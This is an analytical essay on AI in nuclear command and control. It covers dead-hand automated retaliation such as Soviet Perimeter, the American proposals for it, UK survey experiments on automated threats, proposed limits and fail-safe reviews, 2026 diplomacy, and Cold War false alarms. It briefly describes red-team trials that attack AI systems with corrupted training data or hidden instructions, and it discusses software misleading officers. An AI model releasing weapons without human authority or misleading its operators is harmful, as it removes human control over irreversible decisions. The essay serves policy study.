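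The legal basis for the freedom these states defend is consent. In a 1986 judgment on US support for the rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted. A government may therefore decline to limit AI in its nuclear forces without showing that the technology is necessary, or even useful. It may also accept a limit whenever it judges that doing so would make it safer. Because the law leaves that decision to each government, the case for keeping the option open has to rest on evidence about what AI would do to nuclear forces.

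## The case for automated retaliation

Most governments that defended their freedom to use AI in nuclear command also promised that people would decide on any launch. A few American analysts go further and argue that a country may need a dead hand, a system that orders or releases nuclear retaliation if its leaders are dead or out of reach. Few specialists agree, but the argument comes from mainstream deterrence theory, and the Soviet Union built something close to such a system.

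### Why deterrence might call for a machine

A threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if he believes it would still be carried out after his best first strike. A submarine that survives the attack is useless if nobody is left to send it an order, so an attacker could hope to escape punishment by killing the leadership and cutting its communications, a strategy called decapitation. He might also count on a surviving leader's reluctance to retaliate, since by then the threat would have failed and firing back would kill millions of people without saving anyone at home.

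Automation is supposed to deter a first strike by making retaliation more likely. Suppose an attacker would gain G from a first strike but lose C if the victim retaliated, and thinks the probability of retaliation is p. The attacker should hold back if p × C is greater than G. If the attacker thinks there is a 60% chance that a surviving leader would order retaliation and a 50% chance that the order would get through, p is 30%. A machine that could retaliate without a living, willing leader would bring p close to 100%.

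Even a large increase in the chance of retaliation may not matter, because nuclear war is so destructive. If the harm from retaliation (C) is a hundred times the gain from attacking (G), a 30% chance of retaliation is already thirty times what deterrence requires. The calculation is much closer for a government that believes it will be attacked anyway. It expects to suffer C unless a decapitating strike prevents the attack, so even a poor chance of success may look worth taking. Automated retaliation has its best claim to be necessary in this case, because a dead hand would remove that chance.

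The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up a choice can be an advantage. If one side visibly cannot back down, only the other can still prevent a disaster. He also saw that a threat can work without being certain to be carried out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but either can move closer to the edge and make a fatal slip more likely.

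Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea of commitment to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War*, published the same year. He imagined a doomsday machine, a device able to destroy all human life, wired to sensors across the United States and programmed to go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. It would be frightening, persuasive and almost impossible to stop, as a deterrent should be. Kahn nevertheless rejected it because nobody could control it and a failure would kill too many people. A dead hand is closer to the "homicide pact machine" he also described, which would guarantee only that the two enemies destroyed each other.

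In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if his opponent sees him do it. If the opponent isn't looking, or has thrown out his own wheel, they crash. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* uses the same idea. As the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* recalls, American leaders fail to stop a rogue general's attack, which sets off the Soviet doomsday machine. The Soviet leaders had not yet told anyone about the machine.

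### What Perimeter leaves to people

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in the 1980s, and Moscow did not announce it. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that it then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one, the system checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, launch authority passed to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. A launch order would go out by rockets that broadcast launch codes to the surviving forces.

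Accounts differ on what the officer had to do. *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019) says that people were to be fully involved whatever happened, and that the machine only gathered information for the person in charge. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, the main American advocates of a dead hand, give people a smaller role. Their 2019 article, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, quotes the journalist David Hoffman's description of the system as "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. Their 2024 article in War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes a system that treats lost contact as proof of decapitation and launches without going through an officer.

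These accounts can be reconciled, because everything after the officer's decision to launch could be automatic. Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviets considered a version with nobody in the bunker and decided against it. Public evidence does not establish how much discretion the officer had. If he had orders to launch whenever the sensors had registered an explosion and the link was dead, his job was to apply a rule, though he could still have refused. There is also no public evidence showing what software the system runs today. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved.

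Perimeter was secret, which made it a poor threat, so it probably had another purpose as well. Lowther and McGiffin note that it ensured the Soviet Union could retaliate after a first strike even if its leaders died. A leader with that assurance has less reason to fire on a warning that may be false. This is the best argument that a dead hand could make nuclear war less likely, but it depends on the design. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a radar track.

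The United States had its own communications rockets, but Reiner and Wehsener report that fear of accidents kept it from ever combining them into a dead hand.

### The American proposal

Lowther and McGiffin published their 2019 article in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about defence. They feared that faster and stealthier Russian and Chinese weapons would leave a president six minutes at most to decide, and they considered three remedies:

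- The United States could build forces better able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on road and rail vehicles.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent.
- It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had little time and a reason to negotiate.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose one of the responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out. They presented it as a step beyond Perimeter, because the software would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

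They were less sure of this idea than their title suggests. They conceded that AI often fails and that no program can learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one learned Go. They also wrote that the choice among the options was not their primary concern. Their article is a weak basis for a claim of military necessity, at least in the Lieber Code's sense of indispensable measures, because it offers three other ways to solve the problem.

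In their later, more detailed version, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers soon after an election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and, in a crisis, show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before an assessment went forward, and any disagreement would bring in a person.

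Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision whether to retaliate for the first time in a real attack. Rehearsing that decision in peacetime is a good idea, and it does not require an automated retaliation system.

The automatic mode is much harder to defend. It would respond to incoming weapons rather than explosions, so it lacks Perimeter's main safeguard, and an error in the warning system could cause a launch. The rule about disagreement would also work worst in the emergency the system is meant for. An attack that destroyed satellites and radars would leave the algorithms with partial and conflicting data, and the decision would then go to a president who might be dead.

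American law weighs against automated retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the president has already authorised the launch, but he would have done so months or years before the real attack, in response to an imagined one.

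### Submarines, letters and deputies

O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied to the proposal within a month in *Whither Skynet?*. His simplest point was that the United States always has missile submarines at sea, so an attacker cannot escape retaliation by destroying Washington and the silos. The crews could carry orders written in advance in case none could reach them after an attack. British submarines already carry letters of last resort, which each prime minister writes and a submarine's commander opens only if the government no longer exists. O'Brien also recommended mobile command posts, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft so that the president could stay aloft longer while deciding.

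A government can also prepare for decapitation by delegating launch authority, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An officer with that authority might fire without good reason, but he can also take account of things nobody foresaw. For example, he can wait if a single bomb has exploded and a foreign government insists it was an accident. A response chosen a year earlier would allow for that only if someone had thought of it.

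O'Brien doubted that software could cope with the evidence available in a war, which, unlike the position of the stones in a game of Go, can be in doubt. He expected an enemy to feed false data to the sensors beforehand, then attack the satellites and networks once the fighting began. He also questioned whether a system designed to tolerate such disturbances would do any better than the people it replaced.

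A mistaken launch would also be irreversible. Suppose, for illustration, that a dead hand cut the risk of a decapitating attack from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000. It would make nuclear war less likely only if its risk of launching by mistake were below 1 in 2,000 a year. No test could establish that a real system met such a standard. And the better a country's submarines are, the less a dead hand can reduce the risk of decapitation.

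The case for automated retaliation is strongest for a state with few weapons, no secure submarines and a leader whom an enemy might hope to kill. North Korea comes closest to this description. Its nuclear law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law refers to a plan decided in advance and does not mention a machine, so it may mean officers acting on standing orders. A state in this position is also likely to have poor warning sensors, which would make an automated response especially dangerous.

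### Does an automated threat make the other side back down?

Schwartz and Horowitz, who oppose automated launch, tested the theory of commitment in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

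Members of the public read one of the two explicit threats, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. For the second and third surveys, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which made the contrast less stark. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat under Putin's control.

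| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

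The public found the automated threat more credible in both surveys, but the evidence that it made people back down is weaker. In the first survey, the share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%, yet between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. The second survey found no significant effect on support for crossing it.

The MPs were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions. This is odd because, in theory, automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when facing a computer that nobody could bargain with, or that automation gave them a better excuse to offer voters. The result could also be due to chance, since only 117 MPs took part and this was the only one of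 the three outcomes measured that showed a significant difference (p ≈ 0.02).

Making the threat explicit also affected the MPs more than automating it. *Out of the Loop* reports that they first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. An explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control then raised their reluctance to cross the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating the threat added another 0.18. A government that wanted to coerce Britain could get most of the effect without giving up control of its weapons.

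Real governments would also lack the certainty the researchers gave their respondents. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a state would be unlikely to share its source code and would have a reason to bluff. The paper argues that a rival might back down even if it only suspected the claim was true. That is plausible, but the surveys did not test it.

The results offer little support for an American dead hand, because the experiments tested a threat made to protect a conquest, not retaliation for an attack on the leadership. People may doubt that Putin would risk nuclear war over Estonia but still believe that Russia would retaliate for an attack on Moscow. Automation can add the most credibility when people doubt that a human would carry out the threat, so it may be more useful to an aggressor than to a country defending itself. Schwartz and Horowitz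 advise NATO countries not to build such systems and recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats.

### Hesitation as part of deterrence

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, rejects the assumption that human reluctance is a flaw for engineers to remove. His article *Salvific User Error* appeared in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*, a journal published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026). Orlando grants that a dead hand offers certainty, since the strikes would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. But he draws on Schelling and Bernard Brodie, another early theorist of deterrence, to argue that deterrence also needs time, communication and the chance to reassess. These depend on people, whose doubt, fear and caution have kept false alarms from becoming wars.

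In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling observed that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only with an implied promise not to shoot if they stop. A government whose machine might fire because of a software fault can't reliably make that promise. Its rival then has less reason to hold back, and perhaps a reason to attack the machine first.

Hesitation also affects the response to a real attack, which is a problem for Orlando's argument. An officer who doubts a false alarm might also doubt a true one, and an enemy could plan on that hesitation. This matters much less for a country whose submarines would survive to retaliate later.

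Orlando also concedes to the other side that suspicion of automated retaliation strengthens deterrence. Nobody can guarantee that every nuclear power will obey a ban on automated launch, so an attacker may suspect that retaliation would be automatic and unrestrained by conscience. Orlando likens this to the madman theory, the idea that leaders can gain by seeming irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. He still concludes that automating the decision would not make nuclear powers more secure. The two claims are compatible because, if suspicion is enough to deter, a state can get the benefit without automating the decision and keep an officer who can refuse.

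## The case for agreed limits

An officer who can refuse to launch will do so only if he has reason to doubt the order. If software has filtered the radar data, summarised the intelligence and proposed the response, he may see nothing wrong. Many analysts and governments therefore want limits on AI in nuclear command to be agreed in peacetime, because nobody can test a program or negotiate a rule in the 15 minutes before a missile lands. Some accept AI in supporting roles but would keep it out of other roles. Others want a binding international rule and regard any limit as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

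### Fencing off some uses

Four American proposals show how a government could allow some uses of AI in its nuclear forces and exclude the rest. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*), offers five principles and six tests for judging each use. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes trials for the Pentagon to run before it adopts a system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, calls for independent safety reviews in every nuclear-armed state in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, proposes "firebreaks" in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear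 War*. These are barriers to stop AI from starting or escalating a nuclear war.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Uses with high stakes, little time for checking or no clear right answer | Six tests for each use | Each government, on itself |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance, most strictly where a failure could escalate a conflict | Trials for false output, over-trust and resistance to attack | The Pentagon's AI office and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) |
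| Nuclear Threat Initiative | No fixed list; whatever reviewers find unsafe | Periodic independent reviews | Each government, on itself |
| Kimball | AI connected to launch authority; AI that selects nuclear targets | Physical separation, automatic blocks and a ban on some software | Nuclear-armed states, by agreement, with reports and audits |

Lin, a Stanford researcher, starts from the principle that people are the most important part of nuclear command. He thinks a promise to keep a human in the loop is too weak, because a government could automate every step from the satellite to a confident recommendation and still keep that promise, as long as the leader gave the order. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control". They have no fixed definition either, but he argues they make officials ask what the human is there to do. His other principles are that the risk of AI depends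 on the forces and war plans it serves, and that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. He also holds that governments should restrain themselves and should not count on international agreements to restrain AI.

To decide where to restrain itself, a government would apply Lin's six tests. A use of AI is less risky if:

- a mistake would do little harm;
- companies already use something similar, so there is experience to learn from;
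- people have time to check the output;
- there is a right answer to compare it with;
- the rest of the system can work without it;
- something independent of the AI can prevent the worst result if it fails.

Lin says these tests measure different things and cannot be combined into a score, but also that a use makes more sense the more tests it passes. Counting passes could mislead. A program that classified missile tracks might pass four tests because companies also combine sensor data, missile tests supply some correct answers, officers could work without the program, and their conference calls provide an independent check. But it would fail the tests of stakes and time, which matter most in a nuclear alert. A cautious government would treat those two failures as close to disqualifying, however many other tests the program passed.

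A defender of the freedom to integrate AI could object that the tests permit it mainly where it makes little difference. Software that predicts when an antenna will fail passes easily, but hardly anyone opposes it, while software that might help a president in the last ten minutes fails because the time is so short. This is a real drawback, but the lack of time that makes help valuable also makes mistakes hard to catch.

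### Trials and reviews

The Federation of American Scientists memo, by a fellow in a policy training programme, is more practical and proposes three tests. Testers would first measure how often a model invents facts, using data close to what it would handle in service, some of it secret. They would then watch real operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether the operators defer to it too readily. Finally, a team would attack the system with known methods, such as corrupted training data or hidden instructions, and record how the software and its operators responded.

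Five American defence and nuclear bodies would write the rules for these trials, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply them with STRATCOM. That office and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials settle what the arsenal needs. However, the memo includes no pass mark. STRATCOM would also help to write the rules, run the trials and use the software that passed, so it could be judging a tool it badly wanted.

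The best reply from advocates of AI is that the trials need a fair comparison. Tired officers also misread data, and the old software they rely on has raised false alarms. A trial that counted only the AI's errors could rule out a system that would make warning safer. Testers could meet this objection by running each exercise twice, with and without the AI.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's fail-safe reviews would cover whole systems rather than single products. Reviewers independent of the operators would periodically look for ways a weapon could be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The organisation argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, for instance that a system mostly behaves as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately.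 It also says that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

Reviewers would have to look well beyond NC3. Shanahan wants them to examine the conventional sensors, intelligence systems and networks that inform nuclear decisions, including the image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds targets in surveillance footage. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander, Richard Correll, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they allow it to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Correll was not saying that AI had entered the launch procedure, so a review confined to that procedure would miss the work he described.

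Fail-safe reviews are the limit that governments guarding their freedom have the least reason to refuse, because each government would choose its own reviewers, keep the findings secret and decide what to change. Governments could still object that a review every few years will not keep up with software that changes every few months, but that is an argument for reviewing major updates as well. A more serious weakness is that a secret review would not reassure a rival, who could not tell whether the review was thorough or even took place.

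### What a firebreak would block

Kimball would physically separate launch authority from any AI that assists early warning. Officers could receive an algorithm's warning of incoming missiles, but no cable or software would let its output release a weapon. He would also build automatic blocks into command systems to stop any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. His association is still working out the details with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in California and the European Leadership Network, a think tank that promises a menu of specific options on its *Firebreaks* project page.

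One objection is that these barriers would forbid something no leader wants. AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi could easily agree in 2024 to keep AI from deciding on nuclear use because neither would have considered allowing it. Any elected leader who did would face a public in which only 3% think people should trust information from AI at least almost all of the time. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, which favors caution, similarly argues that preventing AI from taking over the weapons does little about the more likely causes of an unintended launch, such as software that distorts what leaders believe.

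Both points are sound, but neither is a reason to reject the proposal. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and some American analysts still argue for automatic retaliation, so the temptation to automate retaliation is real. If nobody wants a direct connection, states lose nothing by giving it up. The second point shows only that physical separation is not enough. Kimball accepts this, calling the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient.

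Kimball's proposed ban on AI in targeting would require militaries to give up more. He would bar the use of AI-assisted software to select targets for war plans and for "adaptive" targeting, in which planners revise strikes after a nuclear war has begun. Lin, by contrast, considers AI reasonably safe for selecting targets in peacetime, because people have time to check each recommendation, but much riskier for selecting them in real time. He also thinks it could be useful for planning a cruise missile's route.

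Lin's argument is more convincing than Kimball's. Planners can spend months checking a list of targets or a flight path and discard a bad suggestion before it enters the plan. Kimball worries that faster planning will leave less room for human oversight of the plans, but a rule about how long people must spend checking them would address this more directly than a ban. The case against adaptive targeting is much stronger, because planners would have to trust software that nobody had ever tried in a nuclear war, with no time to check it.

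A defender could still argue that without such software, a president might have only the large strikes prepared in peacetime, even though a program could have found a smaller one. If a program could reliably do that, banning it might lead to more deaths. But planners can prepare more small options in advance, and they can use AI under Lin's conditions to do so.

### Self-restraint or a binding promise

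Lin argues that each government should manage the risks of its own AI, which it knows better than anyone else. Each also has a strong reason to be careful, because the country whose software caused a mistaken launch would probably suffer retaliation. He doubts that states will reach acceptable agreements, partly because they could not check compliance and partly because each would have to give up civilian and military capabilities that might prove useful.

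Kimball replies that governments can change national policies and executive orders at will. As an example, he cites the State Department's political declaration on military AI. A 2023 draft promised human control over all actions critical to a nuclear decision, but the current version omits the promise. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball asks nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. Military officials would report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check that they followed good practice. In his July speech, he suggested that governments report to a standing group of experts from many countries, which could also consider further limits.

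States have reason to agree on limits because a government that launches by mistake would kill people in another country who had no say in how carefully it tested its software. Fear of retaliation gives that government some reason to prevent such a mistake, but it may accept a risk that those people would not. A rival that knows nothing about the safeguards may also assume there are none and put its forces on higher alert. Reports on the safeguards could ease the rival's fear even if the states never agreed on a ban.

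The risk of helping an enemy justifies keeping designs secret, but not secrecy about everything. An attacker would like to know which model filters the radar data and what confuses it. A government could still disclose that no AI has a connection to launch authority, or that an outside team has tested its warning software, without explaining how to defeat either safeguard.

### Limits on the way to disarmament

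The states that supported UN resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command wanted more than safer arsenals. Introducing the draft, Mexico's delegate said that other governments should read it in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament, and that only eliminating nuclear weapons entirely guarantees safety from them. He still thought it imperative to begin with AI, because inaction could lead to a catastrophe in the meantime.

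Egypt's delegate told the United Nations committee that AI posed real risks throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons, not only in command systems, and that the word "possible" in the resolution's title understated them. He wanted an urgent scientific discussion based on evidence.

In the written explanation of its vote, Zimbabwe (2025) demanded "total and uncompromised human control" of nuclear weapons until states abolish them. It said that computers and AI should never be able to make launch-related decisions. It added that its vote did not authorise any use or threat of nuclear weapons, and that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. It wanted the nuclear powers to account for their progress at the review conferences of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT).

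Zimbabwe's caveat addresses a difficulty for opponents of nuclear weapons. A rule that makes an arsenal safer may also make it look more acceptable, and its owners may use the rule as evidence that they can be trusted with the weapons. These states call the limit temporary because they hope to make arsenals safer without accepting them as legitimate.

But linking limits on AI to abolition gives nuclear-armed states a reason to reject even a harmless limit. A government that relies on deterrence will consider what a rule is meant to achieve in the long run, and Mexico and Zimbabwe say openly that limits should lead to abolition. This is an inference, since no nuclear-armed state gave it as its reason for withholding support from resolution 80/23. It is still the best objection to arguing for limits this way, because it would apply even if the drafters had defined every term. Supporters who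 want an agreement soon would do better to defend the safeguard on its own merits, since a mistaken launch would also be a disaster for those who believe in deterrence.

Switzerland supported the resolution but made the most useful criticism of it. Its delegate wanted the text to say more about AI's benefits. The delegate also said that the paragraph on technical weaknesses might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident, and that the resolution was too vague about how the follow-up work should proceed.

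Switzerland is right about direct causation wherever people stand between the software and the weapon, because an error must then mislead someone before it can cause a launch. The danger is less immediate but still not small, since critics fear precisely that AI will mislead the person in charge. The complaint about benefits is stronger. Lin gives two examples of AI that would improve human control. The Pentagon continuously checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons, looking at such things as debts, drinking and security violations, and AI could flag cases for a human to examine. AI could also help confirm a person's identity at a weapons site, for instance from the way they walk. A text that encouraged such uses while restricting others would have been harder to dismiss as hostile to technology.

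### The appeal from Rome

In July 2026 more than 200 people met for three days at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's traditional summer retreat, to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration in Rome on 16 July.

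The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also asks nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews and to prevent cyberattacks on one another's nuclear command systems. Its other requests are much broader, and include a coordinated slowdown in the development of advanced AI and negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time.

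The proposed treaty is milder than it first sounds, because the word "reckless" implies that careful integration would be allowed. That puts the participants close to those who would prohibit only certain uses. But the participants did not define "reckless", and no government will admit that its own plans are reckless. A treaty would need a list of forbidden uses, such as Kimball's, or a required procedure, such as the reviews. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on governments turning it into rules.

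A defender of the freedom to integrate AI could also object that the declaration combines too many requests. A government might welcome fail-safe reviews but refuse to discuss abolition, or want protection from cyberattacks without slowing its AI companies. However, the requests do not depend on one another, so a government could begin with the reviews without waiting for a treaty.

The participants also wanted states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide and stop planning to launch on warning. These steps would reduce the danger from AI without regulating any software. Lin makes the same connection in his principle about forces and war plans. A country without vulnerable silo-based missiles would not need to launch on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous, whether a person or a model raised it. He takes no position on whether the United States should scrap its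 silos. Advocates of this approach have to overcome Correll's objection to lowering the alert level of silo-based missiles. If they did, they would also weaken one of the main arguments for using AI, because leaders with more time to decide have less need for its speed.

### What diplomacy produced in 2026

The best opportunity for a common text came in spring 2026, when the members of the NPT met to review the treaty. A proposal that humans must retain control of NC3 had unusually broad support at first, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). Those that endorsed some version of it included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries.

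The second revision of the draft outcome called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* found that the third revision dropped both and made only a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. Those who had complained that resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits would have found this wording more balanced. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts.

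The conference then failed for other reasons. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, prepared four versions of the outcome but did not put the last to a decision, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. He said a very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. In Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, diplomats said that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran and that Iran refused to accept it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. The drafters had already removed the passage on human control, so a deal over Iran would not have restored it. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, so a successful conference would not have committed them either.

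Governments were more willing to make the same promise unilaterally. In a report to the conference, which Kimball quotes, Russia said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this approach an "immutable constant". The United States promised in its own report to keep a human in the loop in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions. Seven months earlier, Russia had told the UN that any commitment would be speculative until states defined human control, but it evidently considered the concept clear enough to describe its own practice.

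Talks outside the NPT did not fill the gap. Another UN resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges on military AI, which Kimball describes as inconclusive. He campaigns for stricter rules and wanted more from the exchanges, but the General Assembly had asked for an exchange of views rather than a negotiation. He is also disappointed in the separate summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, Seoul and, in 2026, A Coruña. The United States, Russia and China gave them too little support, and the agenda was too broad for much work on nuclear weapons.

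In September Kimball urged President Trump and President Xi to begin direct talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems. Two governments can discuss secret equipment more freely than a conference of nearly two hundred can, and these two could build on their 2024 statement on human control. That statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so new talks would also have to cover warning and decision support, where both governments may want to use AI.

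## Does AI make a mistaken launch more or less likely?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on nuclear use, but their agreement did not cover the early-warning software that would alert them to an attack. Some analysts want AI in early warning because it could prevent false alarms and give leaders more time to think. Others fear that it would make mistakes nobody could explain, especially in unfamiliar situations, and that officers would trust it anyway.

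*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives arguments on both sides. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. But Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military events that a model may have no information about.

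Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), note that AI might also miss fewer real attacks. This could indirectly reduce false alarms, because engineers who fear missing an attack have to make sensors sensitive enough to react to harmless things too. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missed attacks and false alarms a continuing problem. They counted 3,703 routine conference calls in 18 months about harmless detections or changes to the sensors.

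### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe officers calmly checking the system, while others describe near panic. Scientists fixed the problem within weeks.

AI would probably not have prevented this alarm. A model trained on moonrises would not have mistaken this one for an attack, but the designers had not thought of the moon, so they would have had no reason to include moonrises in the training data. The 99.9% figure is also a reason to be wary of the confidence levels that machines report. The computer could presumably compare an attack only with the other explanations its programmers had given it, and a learned model has a similar problem with anything unlike its training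 examples.

The alarm of 9 November 1979 began inside the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack, for a test of the computers, somehow reached the live warning display. This corrects the usual story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. The attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser was a minute from calling him when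 an aide rang to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, the defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter that officers had noticed anomalies within a minute and judged the warning false in under six minutes. The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles, but radars that were working normally had detected none. According to another posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The two accounts conflict, and Brown had a reason to reassure the president.

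A simple rule that compared the display with the sensors would have exposed this error almost at once, without any machine learning. A learned model given only the display data might have made matters worse, because engineers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, and the screens were showing a simulated attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the signs of an all-out attack as unmistakable to operators.

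A faulty 46-cent chip set off two more alarms in June 1980. To check that its lines to the other command posts were open, NORAD continually sent them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June, SAC's screens showed 2 missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that officers soon recognised the data as false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures.

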